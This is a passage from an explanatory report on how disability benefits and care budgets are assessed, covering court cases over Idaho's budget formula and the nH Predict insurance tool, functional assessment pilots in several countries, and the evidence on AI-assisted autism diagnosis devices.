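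A formula like this is easy to follow once someone discloses it, but its accuracy depends on the dollar amounts, which Idaho had calculated from very bad data. The state began with 3,512 participants' records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 had identity numbers that matched nobody in its systems, and others had missing payments or absurd figures, including a budget of $24 million for one person. The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them. The formula was therefore based on about a fifth of the original records, and one region of Idaho was substantially underrepresented.

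The state replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound result. That could be true if the discarded records resembled the ones it kept, but the state had not checked why the last group failed. Judge Lynn Winmill reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones.

Officials themselves estimated that the formula gave inadequate budgets to 10 to 15 per cent of participants, but they pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget. Winmill answered that the average could be adequate even if hundreds of people had too little. The state had never checked how many budgets were too small, and it had not updated the formula every year as it knew it should. A manager testified that the department had always meant to test the formula but stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began.

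Human review had once caught some of the mistakes. When participants asked staff to reconsider a budget, staff raised it in 62 per cent of cases. People with a good case are the most likely to ask, so the share of all budgets that were too low may have been smaller. The state then abolished this form of review.

The remaining appeal process was hard to use. A participant had to show that a larger budget was necessary for "health and safety", which no regulation defined. Hearing officers had no power to change the budget. Participants could not use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence, because its publisher claimed copyright and confidentiality. A few points in the booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian, and the state no longer paid anyone to help them appeal.

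In March 2016 Winmill ruled that because the formula was unreliable, it arbitrarily deprived participants of their benefits and violated their constitutional right to due process, which requires the state to follow fair procedures before taking something from a person. He ordered the state to plan regular tests, define "health and safety" and make sure each participant had someone suitable to help with an appeal. In June, the *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) gave participants the right to inspect and copy the state's budget methods.

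Diagnosis played a small part. Applicants needed documents showing a developmental disability to enter the programme, but everyone whose budget fell had already passed that test. The assessors recorded mostly what people could do. They also scored tasks such as copying a circle and converted the total into an equivalent age, much as Goddard had described adults by mental age. Describing adults this way is demeaning, but nothing in the ruling suggests that it caused the cuts. The plaintiffs also argued that the budget limits discriminated against people with developmental disabilities compared with other disabled people. Winmill dismissed that claim because other groups faced budget limits too.

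#### A decade without a replacement

Idaho agreed in a settlement to develop a new tool and hoped to have it within two years. It chose the Supports Intensity Scale, a questionnaire about how much support a person needs. This is closer to what critics of the medical model ask for, but it led to the same dispute over secrecy. The publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, refused to let participants see the user's manual. In 2023 the court ruled that the state could not withhold it, and the publisher then stopped working with Idaho. The ACLU of Idaho (2023) said that 20 states and the District of Columbia were using the questionnaire at the time.

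By March 2025, almost three years after a court deadline, the state still had no new tool. Winmill held the state in contempt in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025). He accepted that officials had worked hard and had chosen the questionnaire in good faith, after consulting a group that included the plaintiffs' own lawyers. He faulted them for delaying the launch without asking the court for more time. A court-appointed expert is now helping both sides look for another tool, but in January 2026 the state was "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

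In the meantime, each participant's budget stays at the highest level the person has received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This does not guarantee care, because a court can require a fair formula without making the state pay carers enough to provide it. News From The States reported that legislators in 2026 cut Idaho's payment rates for home support providers by $21.8 million for the year from July, and that one provider warned some could close. Together with an earlier cut, the reduction comes to 10 per cent. Legislators said part of the $21.8 million had been meant for services linked to the abandoned tool.

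### nH Predict and nursing-home stays

The third dispute concerns a private insurer, and much less of it is settled. Private companies run Medicare Advantage plans under Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people and some younger disabled people. These plans pay for time in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after a patient leaves hospital. naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth bought in 2020, developed nH Predict to estimate, from a database of millions of past patients, how long a patient would need to stay.

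In November 2023 families of patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. Jang (2025) sets out their claims in *When Faulty AI Falls Into the Wrong Hands*. They say the company used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors' judgement, knew it was inaccurate, and relied on few elderly patients appealing. They also say more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that staff decide coverage under Medicare's rules.

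The 90 per cent figure covers only the cases that people challenged, which are likely to be the strongest, so it cannot be the tool's error rate, although many reports have treated it as one. High reversal rates are also normal in these plans. The health research organisation KFF found that in 2023 patients appealed 11.7 per cent of refused requests for advance approval across all Medicare Advantage insurers, and succeeded at least in part 81.7 per cent of the time. So even if the figure in the lawsuit is right, it may have more to do with how insurers refuse care than with this particular software.

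The evidence about how managers used the predictions is better. Jang cites an investigation by the news site STAT, which obtained an internal document showing a 2022 target of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the predicted number of days. The target for 2023 was under 1 per cent. Applied to a single patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, the 2023 target would give staff less than five hours' leeway. A former employee said that missing the target could lead to dismissal. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The rate rose while the company was automating more of its reviews, but the company also made other changes in those years, so the timing does not establish that nH Predict caused the increase.

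In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the families pursue two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith. He was deciding only which claims could go forward, so he made no finding about whether the predictions were accurate or whether staff let them override doctors, and those allegations remain unproven. Patients insured by Humana filed a similar suit over the same tool in December 2023.

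If the allegations are true, the medical model would deserve more of the blame here than in Arkansas or Idaho. Obermeyer, who led the study of the program that used cost in place of need, told STAT that nH Predict did not account for factors outside a patient's clinical condition, such as whether they had family to help. Two people who each broke a hip may have healed equally well after 17 days, but if one lives alone up two flights of stairs, only the other can safely go home. A length of stay taken from past patients is also a proxy label, because it partly reflects how long their insurers were willing to pay.

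A prediction that leaves out the stairs does little harm if a nurse can add another week, but the reported targets made that difficult. Medicare's rules already require these plans to consider each patient's circumstances, and Jang argues that the software may have worked exactly as an insurer would want. naviHealth advertised that it could reduce "unnecessary" spending, and an executive in the same corporate group wrote that it had shortened nursing-home stays by 15 to 25 per cent. Some of the days cut may have been unnecessary, since older people generally prefer to be at home. To find out, someone would have to compare how these patients fared after discharge with similar patients who stayed longer, and insurers seldom publish such a comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) makes the same complaint about insurers' algorithms in Medicaid, where companies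 often claim efficiency gains that nobody independent has checked.

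## Does judging function instead of diagnosis prevent the harm?

Critics of the medical model usually recommend functional assessment, which judges what a person can do and what support they need, whatever the diagnosis. Arkansas and Idaho scored mostly function and still left people without enough care, but their formulas were badly made, so they are not a fair test of the idea. Other governments have tried or planned functional assessment on a much larger scale.

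### Comparing doctors' ratings with daily life

The best-tested questionnaire about function is the World Health Organization Disability Assessment Schedule (WHODAS). In the full version, an interviewer asks 36 questions about how much difficulty the person has had in the past 30 days with things such as standing for half an hour, washing, making friends and finishing the housework. The person rates each difficulty from "none" to "extreme or cannot do", and the answers are converted into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more difficulty.

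When people answer questions about functioning, they describe their lives as they are, with whatever help, equipment and barriers they have. Someone with a spinal cord injury who gets around the house easily in a wheelchair would report little difficulty doing so. OECD's *A new methodology to assess functioning for disability in Croatia* calls this measuring performance. The alternative is to measure capacity, or what a body could do if surroundings made no difference.

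Between 2018 and 2024, ten countries tried WHODAS on about 31,000 people, most of them current or recent applicants for disability status. Nearly all these countries decided claims mainly on medical evidence, so researchers could often compare a doctor's rating with a WHODAS score for the same person.

The most precise comparison comes from Greece, where committees of three doctors use an official table to turn an applicant's diagnosis into a percentage of disability. Tables of this kind began as a way to compensate injured soldiers and workers, and might give 5 per cent for a lost finger and 50 per cent for a lost leg. *Psychometric Properties of the 12-Item World Health Organization Disability Assessment Schedule* (Theotokatos, Escorpizo and colleagues, 2023) studied 10,163 applicants whom another doctor had also interviewed with a shorter, 12-question WHODAS. The correlation between the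 committees' percentages and the WHODAS scores was 0.243, so the percentages accounted for only about 6 per cent (0.243 squared) of the variation in how much difficulty people reported.

The OECD chapter reports similar mismatches elsewhere:

| Country | People interviewed | How official ratings compared with WHODAS |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2,202 | The official groups did not consistently put people in order of difficulty |
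| Bulgaria | 3,118 | Doctors separated moderate from severe disability poorly, but did better with very severe disability |
| Azerbaijan | 2,375 | Every official group, including people refused disability status, ranged from no difficulty to very severe difficulty |
| Uzbekistan | 3,704 | Doctors rated almost 90 per cent as severely disabled, but only about 10 per cent had severe difficulty on WHODAS |

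In Greece, a switch to WHODAS would probably help people with mental illness. Among applicants with mental and behavioural disorders, those with the lowest official percentages had the highest average WHODAS score, 54. Among people born with malformations, those with the highest official percentages had the lowest average score, 41. A doctor can see a malformed hand, and the table gives it a number, but the person may have used that hand all their life. The pilots cannot show how many people would gain or lose support, because that depends on where a government sets the threshold.

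The OECD takes these mismatches as confirmation that nobody can infer disability from a diagnosis. A weak correlation shows that the two measures differ, but not which one is wrong. To find out, researchers would need a third measure, such as home visits to a sample of applicants. Everyone in the Greek study had also applied for benefits. The correlation would probably be higher in the general population, which includes healthy people who would score low on both measures.

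The analysts of all ten pilots judged WHODAS reliable. In Greece, people who reported difficulty on one question strongly tended to report it on the others, but someone who exaggerated every answer would be just as consistent. Earlier research had found that people report more disability when seeking compensation, so the Greek researchers told applicants that their answers could not affect their benefits, as *The Sociodemographic Factors Related to Disability of Applicants of Welfare Benefits* also records. A working benefits office could not give that assurance. The OECD chapter dismisses the worry about fraud as unsupported by research, and suggests flagging answers that look unusual for someone's condition. That would miss someone who exaggerates consistently, and could cast suspicion on an honest person with an unusual illness.

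WHODAS can also give low scores to people who need support. The OECD suggests several reasons for the low scores in Uzbekistan, including how staff conducted the interviews and the fact that most applicants lived with their families, often large ones, who were expected to look after them. Good care at home reduces the difficulty a person reports. A benefits office that paid according to the score would give less to people whose relatives cared for them unpaid, and would learn how much support they needed only when a relative fell ill.

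Collecting information about function also does nothing if officials ignore it. Moldova already gave WHODAS interviews to everyone who applied for disability status, but the answers had so little effect on decisions that the OECD still classed the system as medical. Lithuania used its own questionnaire about function, but the pilot's analysts found it unreliable and said it did not measure one coherent thing. According to the OECD, questionnaires that Armenia, Estonia and Latvia designed themselves often have similar faults.

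### Britain's points tests

Britain uses two large functional tests. The government uses the Work Capability Assessment, introduced in 2008, to decide who is too ill or disabled to be expected to work. It uses the other test to decide who gets Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit introduced in 2013 that helps with the extra costs of disability whether or not someone has a job. In April 2026, 4 million people in England and Wales were entitled to PIP, according to the interim report of the Timms Review, a government review of PIP led partly by disabled people.

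PIP covers ten daily living activities, such as cooking, washing and managing money, and two mobility activities. For each activity, the regulations list statements, each worth a set number of points. A person who needs an aid to cook a simple meal gets 2 points, one who needs supervision or help gets 4, and one who cannot cook at all gets 8. The totals for daily living and mobility are separate, and for each a person needs 8 points for the standard payment and 12 for the enhanced one. The Work Capability Assessment uses a similar list, and a person who reaches 15 points generally does not have to look for work.

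The two tests treat wheelchairs in opposite ways. PIP measures how far someone can stand and then move, so a man whose legs are paralysed gets the maximum of 12 points for moving around. The Work Capability Assessment measures how far he can get by any means, including a manual wheelchair, so if his arms are strong he may get no points for the same activity. Both results make some sense, because he has extra costs but could also do many jobs. However, a Work Capability assessor can also count a wheelchair that the claimant does not own but could reasonably use, which critics called the "imaginary wheelchair" test. Even when a test judges function, someone still has to decide which surroundings and equipment to count.

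Software has been part of these assessments from the start. Atos, the company that first ran the Work Capability Assessment, used a program called LiMA. Assessors chose phrases from menus to describe a claimant's typical day and the results of an examination. The program then assembled a report and suggested which statements the evidence supported. Assessors could override it, but claimants complained that assessors paid more attention to the screen than to them. In 2010 Malcolm Harrington, an occupational physician who reviewed the assessment for the government, found the process impersonal and mechanistic. He recommended that every report include a personal summary in plain English.

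To claim PIP, a person fills in a long form about how their disability affects them. A health professional working for a contractor usually interviews them by telephone, by video or in person, and writes a report. An official at the Department for Work and Pensions then decides the claim. A claimant who disagrees must ask the department to reconsider before appealing to a tribunal. Claimants have won roughly two-thirds of PIP hearings in recent years, but people with strong cases are the most likely to persist, as with American insurers' refusals.

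The law already requires assessors to count someone as able to do an activity only if the person can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, repeatedly and in a reasonable time. But one person told the Timms Review that pain didn't matter to the assessor, who "just needed a yes or no" on whether the activity was technically possible. About 45 per cent of responses mentioned problems with conditions that vary from day to day. Someone with multiple sclerosis may walk 100 metres on the morning of the interview and spend the next two days in bed. An assessor who knows the disease can at least expect this from the diagnosis, but respondents complained that many assessors lacked that knowledge.

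More than 90 per cent of the responses about the process were negative. People with bad experiences have more reason to reply, so this figure is weak evidence about claimants in general. But at least half of the respondents expressed positive views of PIP itself, so they were not simply hostile to the benefit.

Several also said that managing well counted against them. One wrote, "You are punished for coping." Others avoided exercise because an official might treat it as proof that they had recovered. PIP should partly prevent this because it gives points for needing aids and help. But an assessor who sees that someone has a job may not ask how they manage to keep it. The person with well-managed chronic pain in Newman-Griffis and colleagues' example would face the same risk.

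The points system also makes it easy for ministers to cut spending without changing how they describe disability. In 2025 they proposed that new claimants, and existing ones at their next review, would need at least 4 points in one daily living activity as well as 8 in total. Under that rule, someone who scored 2 points each for cooking, washing, dressing and using the toilet would have received nothing for daily living, although the assessor's findings would have been the same. The government withdrew the plan in July 2025, when many of its own MPs opposed it, and set up the Timms Review.

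### Mental health after reassessment

From 2010 the government used the Work Capability Assessment to reassess people already receiving older incapacity benefits. Public health researcher Ben Barr and colleagues (2016) studied mental health in 149 English local authorities between 2010 and 2013, when officials reassessed about 1.03 million people. They compared trends between areas where larger and smaller shares of the population were reassessed, and adjusted for earlier conditions in each area and for other trends known to affect mental health.

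For every 10,000 people reassessed, there were an estimated 6 additional suicides (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 9), 2,700 additional cases of self-reported mental health problems (548 to 4,840) and 7,020 additional antidepressant prescriptions (3,930 to 10,100). Across England, that came to about 590 additional suicides.

This ecological study compared areas, not individuals, so Barr and colleagues did not know whether any of the people who died had been reassessed. Areas with many people on incapacity benefits were also generally poorer, and the government was cutting other services there at the same time. Adjustment can only account for differences the researchers measured well. The Department for Work and Pensions called the study misleading and stressed that it could not establish cause and effect. The estimate for self-reported problems also seems too high, because it would mean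 one new case for about every four people reassessed, although its confidence interval includes much smaller numbers.

Even so, a harmful effect is plausible, because losing an income, or fearing its loss, can make mental illness worse. In 2014 Mary Hassell, a London coroner, wrote that the trigger for Michael O'Sullivan's suicide had been the assessment that he was fit for work. The assessing doctor had left it to the department to consider the views of O'Sullivan's own doctors, but the official who made the decision never asked for reports from his family doctor, psychiatrist or psychologist. In his case, more attention to medical evidence might have helped.

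Barr and colleagues' results cannot show that functional assessment is worse than diagnosis, because the older benefits had used a points test of function since 1995. The Work Capability Assessment was stricter and dropped most of the older test's exemptions for listed conditions, which had included dementia, tetraplegia and severe mental illness. Some people in the study had therefore been exempt because of their diagnosis and were now assessed on what they could do.

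### Two meanings of "biopsychosocial"

Supporters of Britain's reforms often appealed to the biopsychosocial model, which considers personal factors and surroundings as well as health. Their version came largely from Gordon Waddell, a surgeon who specialised in back pain, and Mansel Aylward, a former chief medical adviser to the Department for Work and Pensions. In 2005, Waddell and Aylward argued that most people on incapacity benefits had "common health problems" such as back pain, anxiety and mild depression, for which doctors often find no damage serious enough to explain years away from work. They thought that people's beliefs, fears and motivation helped to explain these long absences, and that staying off work could harm people's health. They believed the benefits system should encourage people to recover and return to work.

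In 2017 the disability scholars Tom Shakespeare, Nicholas Watson and Ola Abu Alghaib argued that Waddell and Aylward used evidence selectively, lacked a coherent theory and gave governments a reason to blame claimants for not working. The "social" part of the model barely covered inaccessible workplaces, discrimination or a shortage of jobs. Critics also point out that the insurer UnumProvident, which had an interest in reducing disability claims, funded the research centre in Cardiff that Aylward directed. The funding is a reason to check the work carefully, but it doesn't prove that the work is wrong.

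Waddell and Aylward had the strongest evidence for ordinary back pain, since trials had shown that people generally do better if they stay active than if they rest in bed. The mistake was to let an account of common, often temporary complaints guide a system that also assessed people with multiple sclerosis or schizophrenia. Their model also differs from the one behind WHODAS, whose questions cover barriers and other people's attitudes. The Work Capability Assessment covers neither, so a person may score too few points to qualify even if no employer in their town will hire them.

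### The reform of PIP

The government plans to abolish the Work Capability Assessment and use the PIP assessment to decide who gets extra money for ill health, as well as who gets PIP. A claimant would then lose both payments if that one assessment was wrong. In a September annex, the Timms Review (2026) proposed a short first assessment, after which people with serious, well-evidenced conditions could get a quick decision and people in complicated situations could have a longer interview.

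The review's final report came out on 24 November 2026. It recommends a new assessment based on people's real additional costs, their needs and what happens when their condition varies (Department for Work and Pensions, *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system*, 2026). The government immediately accepted two proposals: the fast track for severe, well-evidenced conditions, and fewer reviews for people whose conditions are lifelong or getting worse. It has promised a White Paper on the rest in the new year.

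After more than a decade of scoring function, Britain is about to give diagnosis more weight for some people. The charity Citizens Advice had asked the review to consider this for certain diagnosed conditions that greatly affect function. Britain already has a quick route for people likely to die within twelve months. They skip the long form and the functional assessment, and a doctor or specialist nurse supplies a short report. In April 2026, the department decided these claims in four days on average.

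Critics of the final report disagree about what is wrong with it. Disability News Service's *Timms Review opens door to government cuts* (2026) warns that the government could use it to reduce disabled people's benefits. *Why the Timms Review is the wrong answer to PIP* (Pickles, 2026) argues that the review avoided difficult choices about spending and that claiming should involve some friction. The review's terms required it to stay within official spending forecasts, which already allow for PIP spending to rise in real terms from about £15 billion in 2019–20 to more than £41 billion in 2030–31. If a new assessment found more need than the forecasts allow for, ministers would have to raise the threshold, lower the payments or find more money.

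### Australia's planned assessment

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for individual support such as personal care, therapy and equipment. To join, a person generally needs to be under 65 and have a permanent disability that substantially reduces their ability in an area such as mobility, communication or self-care. The disability rule is based on function, but the agency that runs the scheme also drew up lists of diagnoses to speed up decisions. One list covers conditions likely to satisfy the rule without further evidence about function. It includes autism at levels 2 and 3, the two higher levels of support need. People with level 1 autism have to provide more evidence.

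The list gives families and clinicians a reason to prefer one diagnosis to another. A paediatrician who is unsure whether a boy's autism is level 1 or level 2 knows that level 2 will probably get him help. Maathu Ranjan, a researcher at the Australian National University, has linked Australia's unusually high rate of autism diagnosis partly to the scheme's financial incentives. The children may well need the support, but the incentive makes their diagnoses less reliable. In 2023, an independent review of the scheme recommended basing access more on function and less on diagnosis.

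An earlier attempt to standardise decisions failed. In 2020 the government announced "independent assessments", in which contractors who did not know the applicant would use questionnaires including WHODAS. Bruce Bonyhady, one of the scheme's founders, called the plan "robo-planning". State and federal ministers abandoned it in July 2021 after strong opposition from disabled people.

The government now plans to use version 6 of I-CAN, the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs, which Australian disability researchers developed. A trained assessor interviews the person about their support needs across many parts of life, and the results are used to calculate the person's budget. Guardian Australia reported in December 2025, from internal briefings, that staff would have no discretion to change the calculated budget. It also reported that the appeals tribunal could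 order a new assessment but not set a different amount. Idaho's hearing officers were also unable to set a different amount.

The government has reasonable arguments for a common assessment. Under the existing system, participants often have to pay for reports from therapists and specialists, and people who can afford more detailed reports may get larger budgets. An interview that the agency pays for could be fairer. The government is also worried about the scheme's cost. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub* (2026), the scheme is growing far faster than any comparable programme, partly because people's budgets keep rising, and this growth threatens its future. Both arguments can be true, but they conflict if fairer assessments cost more.

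Critics doubt that I-CAN is ready. In *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, Weisenberger (2026) describes a Senate submission in which an independent researcher questioned the scientific basis of version 6. Weisenberger reports that nobody has properly validated the tool or independently reviewed it for setting the budgets of about 800,000 people. The tool may also legally be a medical device, but the government had not asked the medicines and devices regulator to approve it.

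In 2009, I-CAN's developers published tests of whether assessors using an earlier version agreed with each other and how its scores compared with other measures. Those results are useful, but they cannot validate a budget. Two assessors may agree that a woman needs help getting up and going to bed, but the government still has to decide how many hours that takes and what an hour costs in a remote town. The Arkansas and Idaho formulas failed at this step. The agency could test it by calculating budgets for a sample of people, having experienced planners work out separately what each of them needs, and following those people for a year to see who runs out of money.

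On 19 August 2026, Parliament passed a law changing the scheme, and the government is still consulting on the planning rules and on a new way of deciding who can join. According to NDIS (2026), participants can ask for an early reassessment if there is a significant and lasting change in their function and support needs, or in their living, work, education or family support arrangements. This is broader than a medical test, because a man whose wife can no longer care for him could ask for more help even though his own body has not changed. But the agency has 90 days just to decide whether to reassess him.

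NDIS's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026) announced that the agency would reduce some budgets over the following twelve months, without waiting for the new assessment.

### America's "medically frail"

The United States is about to combine a diagnosis list with a functional test, which could exclude people who fail either one. A 2025 law requires many adults on Medicaid to show that they spend about 80 hours a month on work, volunteering, education or similar activities, starting by January 2027 in 44 states. People who are "medically frail" are exempt, and the law names five such groups: people who are blind or disabled; people with a physical, intellectual or developmental disability that limits daily activities; people with a substance use disorder; people with a disabling mental disorder; and people with a serious or complex medical condition.

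States began preparing lists of diagnosis codes so that their computers could search medical claims and automatically exempt people from Medicaid work requirements. A woman with advanced Parkinson's disease would then keep her coverage without filling in a form or even knowing that the exemption existed. In June 2026 the federal Medicaid agency made this much harder, as KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) explains. States must still make the lists, but a diagnosis alone no longer qualifies anyone. A state must also find that the condition significantly impairs the person's ability to work or do the other required activities. If auditors find poorly supported exemptions, the state may have to pay a penalty.

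Critics of the medical model might welcome the principle that a diagnosis cannot establish what someone can do. But a claim is a request for payment and rarely records whether the patient can work. The same diagnosis code for multiple sclerosis covers a full-time teacher and someone who cannot leave bed. The agency suggests that states combine codes with evidence such as hospital stays, prescriptions and equipment, or use algorithms that score the severity of a person's illness. Such a score would be a proxy label, and it could miss a very ill man who has few claims because he lives two hours from the nearest specialist.

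States must search claims from the previous 12 months before they ask a person for information, and they may not consider anything older. The length of this look-back period greatly affects people who seldom see a doctor. If a person's condition appears in a claim every *T* months, and the state searches the last *L* months at a random moment, the chance that the search finds a claim is *L*/*T*, up to 100 per cent.

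| Time between recorded visits | 3-month search | 12-month search | 24-month search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 18 months | 17% | 67% | 100% |
| 36 months | 8% | 33% | 67% |

Real visits are less regular than this, and doctors do not always enter a code that is on the state's list. A new applicant may have no claims, however long the search period. The federal agency reasons that old information may not reflect someone's current condition. That is a fair point about a broken leg or an episode of depression, but a much weaker one about Down syndrome or an amputation. The rule requires states to verify the exemption at least once a year, even when the condition is very unlikely to change.

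When the data are not enough, someone has to provide evidence. States can accept a person's own statement during 2027 if they have no reliable information, but from January 2028 they can do so only once in a period of enrolment. After that, many people will need a doctor to confirm they cannot meet the requirement. New Hampshire asked for a doctor's confirmation in an earlier work programme, and patients had trouble getting exemptions because family doctors often resisted signing. A doctor who knows a patient has severe arthritis may not know whether the patient could manage a desk job, and may not want to guess.

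The rule could also exclude people from the exemption because their treatment works. It defines a "serious or complex" condition by how severe the illness is. KFF contrasts this with other definitions, which include people who would become seriously ill if their treatment stopped. A man whose medication controls his epilepsy may be able to work, so he would not be exempt. If he loses his job and misses the deadline for reporting his hours, he could lose the coverage that pays for the medication.

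Experience in Arkansas suggests that many people will lose coverage for such reasons. The state introduced a work requirement for Medicaid in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped it in 2019. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues at Harvard surveyed residents and estimated that more than 95 per cent of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Most of them were not disabled, but the finding shows how easily people who qualify can fail to prove it. An automatic exemption based on diagnosis would spare some disabled people from having to prove that they qualify.

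### When a list of diagnoses helps

A diagnosis list protects people when an agency uses it to approve applicants but not to refuse them, as Social Security does with its fast track for aggressive cancers and rare diseases. The same list would do great harm if every applicant needed a diagnosis on it, because people with no diagnosis could not get support.

The conditions on the list matter too. Suppose 980 of 1,000 people with a severe disease qualify for support, and a functional assessment wrongly refuses one in ten of the people who qualify. Assessing everyone would deny support to 98 people who qualify. Approving everyone with the diagnosis would deny nobody and would pay 20 people who do not qualify. If only 300 of 1,000 people with a milder condition qualify, the assessment would wrongly refuse 30 of them, but automatic approval would pay 700 people who do not qualify. The list is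 clearly better for the first disease. For the second, a government would have good reason to assess people individually and spend money on making the assessment more accurate.

These numbers are invented, but a government could collect real ones by giving careful functional assessments to a random sample of people with each condition. It could then list the conditions for which almost everyone qualifies. The Bulgarian pilot suggests that this would work best for very severe disability, where doctors' ratings matched people's reported difficulties most closely. For conditions such as autism, the list would need to specify severity as well as the diagnosis, and officials would have to check whether clinicians had started to diagnose the qualifying level more often.

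A list of qualifying diagnoses can also spare people from repeated assessments. Someone with a progressive disease may need more help each year, so a reviewer should ask what has changed, not whether the person is still disabled. People whose conditions vary or respond to treatment need different protection, because a single interview may fall on a good day. An assessor could ask what a bad week is like, how often they have one, and what would happen without their medication or helper.

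## What do AI diagnostic tools get right and wrong about disability?

Fast tracks and exemptions based on a diagnosis help only people who have one, and an autism diagnosis can take years to get. Autism is a lifelong condition that affects social communication and involves repetitive behaviour or intense, narrow interests. No blood test or scan detects it, so clinicians diagnose it from a child's behaviour and history. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) notes that specialists can reliably diagnose autism at 18 months, but that the average American child is over four at diagnosis.

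The US regulator, the FDA, has authorised two devices meant to help diagnose autism, Canvas Dx in 2021 and EarliPoint in 2022. Both are for young children whose parents or doctors already have concerns, and both are supposed to assist a clinician, who still makes the diagnosis. In a review of such products in *Digital Mental Health*, Albitar, Ulisse and colleagues (2026) warn doctors to treat authorisation as permission to sell a device and to judge separately whether it works.

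### Canvas Dx

Canvas Dx, made by Cognoa, relies on people to watch the child. A parent answers about 20 questions on a phone and uploads two short home videos. A trained analyst watches the videos and answers about 30 more questions, and a doctor answers about 15. The software combines the answers, 64 in all, and returns a positive, negative or indeterminate result. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of small flowcharts, each correcting some of the errors of those before it.

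Cognoa trained the software on the records of thousands of children whom clinicians had diagnosed with autism or found not to have it. The questions also come from clinicians' own methods. According to *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*, Cognoa's early research found that 7 of the 93 items in a standard interview with parents were enough to classify autism with 99.9 per cent accuracy. This is less impressive than it looks, because the diagnoses relied on the same interview. But it does suggest that much of the interview, which lasts over two hours, is repetition.

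The main trial took place at 14 sites in six states in 2019 and 2020, and 425 children with signs of developmental delay completed it. A specialist diagnosed each child, at least one other reviewed the case, and none of the specialists knew the device's result.

| Canvas Dx result | Autistic | Other developmental condition | No condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
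| Indeterminate | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |

Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, is the share of autistic children who test positive, and specificity is the share of non-autistic children who test negative. Among the 135 children who got a clear answer, sensitivity was 98.4 per cent and specificity was 78.9 per cent. The other 68 per cent of children in the trial got no clear answer. The device identified 63 of all 122 autistic children in the trial, or just over half.

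It is sensible for a device to abstain when the evidence is weak, because a wrong answer could send a family away for years. The problem is which children got no answer. Specialists graded most of the autistic children by how much support they needed:

| Support needed | Autistic children | Positive on Canvas Dx |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (some) | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| Level 2 (substantial) | 51 | 18 (35%) |
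| Level 3 (very substantial) | 65 | 44 (68%) |

Level 1 included only five children, too few to say much about, but the difference between levels 2 and 3 is large. The device did best with children whose autism was probably the most obvious. It also gave no clear result for 79 of the 106 children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which often occurs with autism. Other software may do better. Princeton Engineering's *Digital screening tool distinguishes autism from ADHD* (2026) describes a tool that identified autism in children who had both.

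Cognoa changed the device's thresholds in 2023 so that more children would get a clear answer. *An analysis of the real world performance of an artificial intelligence based autism diagnostic* (Salomon and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 254 prescriptions after authorisation. The device gave a clear answer for 63 per cent of these children. Sensitivity was 99.1 per cent and specificity 81.6 per cent. More than half of the children were autistic, compared with 29 per cent in the trial, and this higher share probably also made clear answers more common.

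In April 2025, the FDA (2025) allowed Cognoa to retrain the software, adjust its thresholds and add questions under an agreed plan, without applying for a new clearance each time. Cognoa did no new clinical testing for that application. The plan lets Cognoa correct faults quickly, but families may use a version that no published trial has tested.

The best argument for Canvas Dx is speed. Sohl, Linstead and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*, studied 80 children in Missouri whose primary care doctors used it. The autistic children received a diagnosis after an average of 39 days, while nearby specialist centres had typical waits of 180 to 264 days for a first appointment. Most of that gain probably came from the doctors, since all seven had already trained to diagnose autism without the device and only three agreed that it saved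 time overall.

Every clear result in the Missouri study matched the doctor's diagnosis. However, the doctors saw the result before they decided, so they may have agreed with the device because it was right or because they deferred to it. Only two of the 42 clear results were negative, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether the device can rule autism out. Cognoa paid for the devices, and some of the researchers worked for the company.

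Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu (2026), in *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, tried Canvas Dx at a specialist clinic in Washington, D.C., where families were waiting more than a year. The tool gave clear results for 22 of 28 children, and 20 of those results agreed with the specialist.

Many disabled children cannot use Canvas Dx. Sohl and colleagues list the manufacturer's exclusions, which include deafness, blindness, a history of seizures, physical impairments that affect the hands, and genetic conditions such as fragile X syndrome. The exclusions make sense because a deaf child, for example, may fail to respond to their name without being autistic. But children with epilepsy or fragile X, who have to stay on the waiting list, are more likely than other children to be autistic, and doctors may already be overlooking their autism because of the first diagnosis.

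### EarliPoint

EarliPoint uses a camera, not questionnaires, to track where a child looks while watching short videos of people interacting. To build the test, Jones, Klaiman and colleagues showed about 12 minutes of video to 719 children aged 16 to 30 months (*Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement*, 2023). They then searched for moments when most of the non-autistic children looked at the same place and most of the autistic children looked somewhere else, such as at a toy in the background. The software scores a new child on where they look during those moments.

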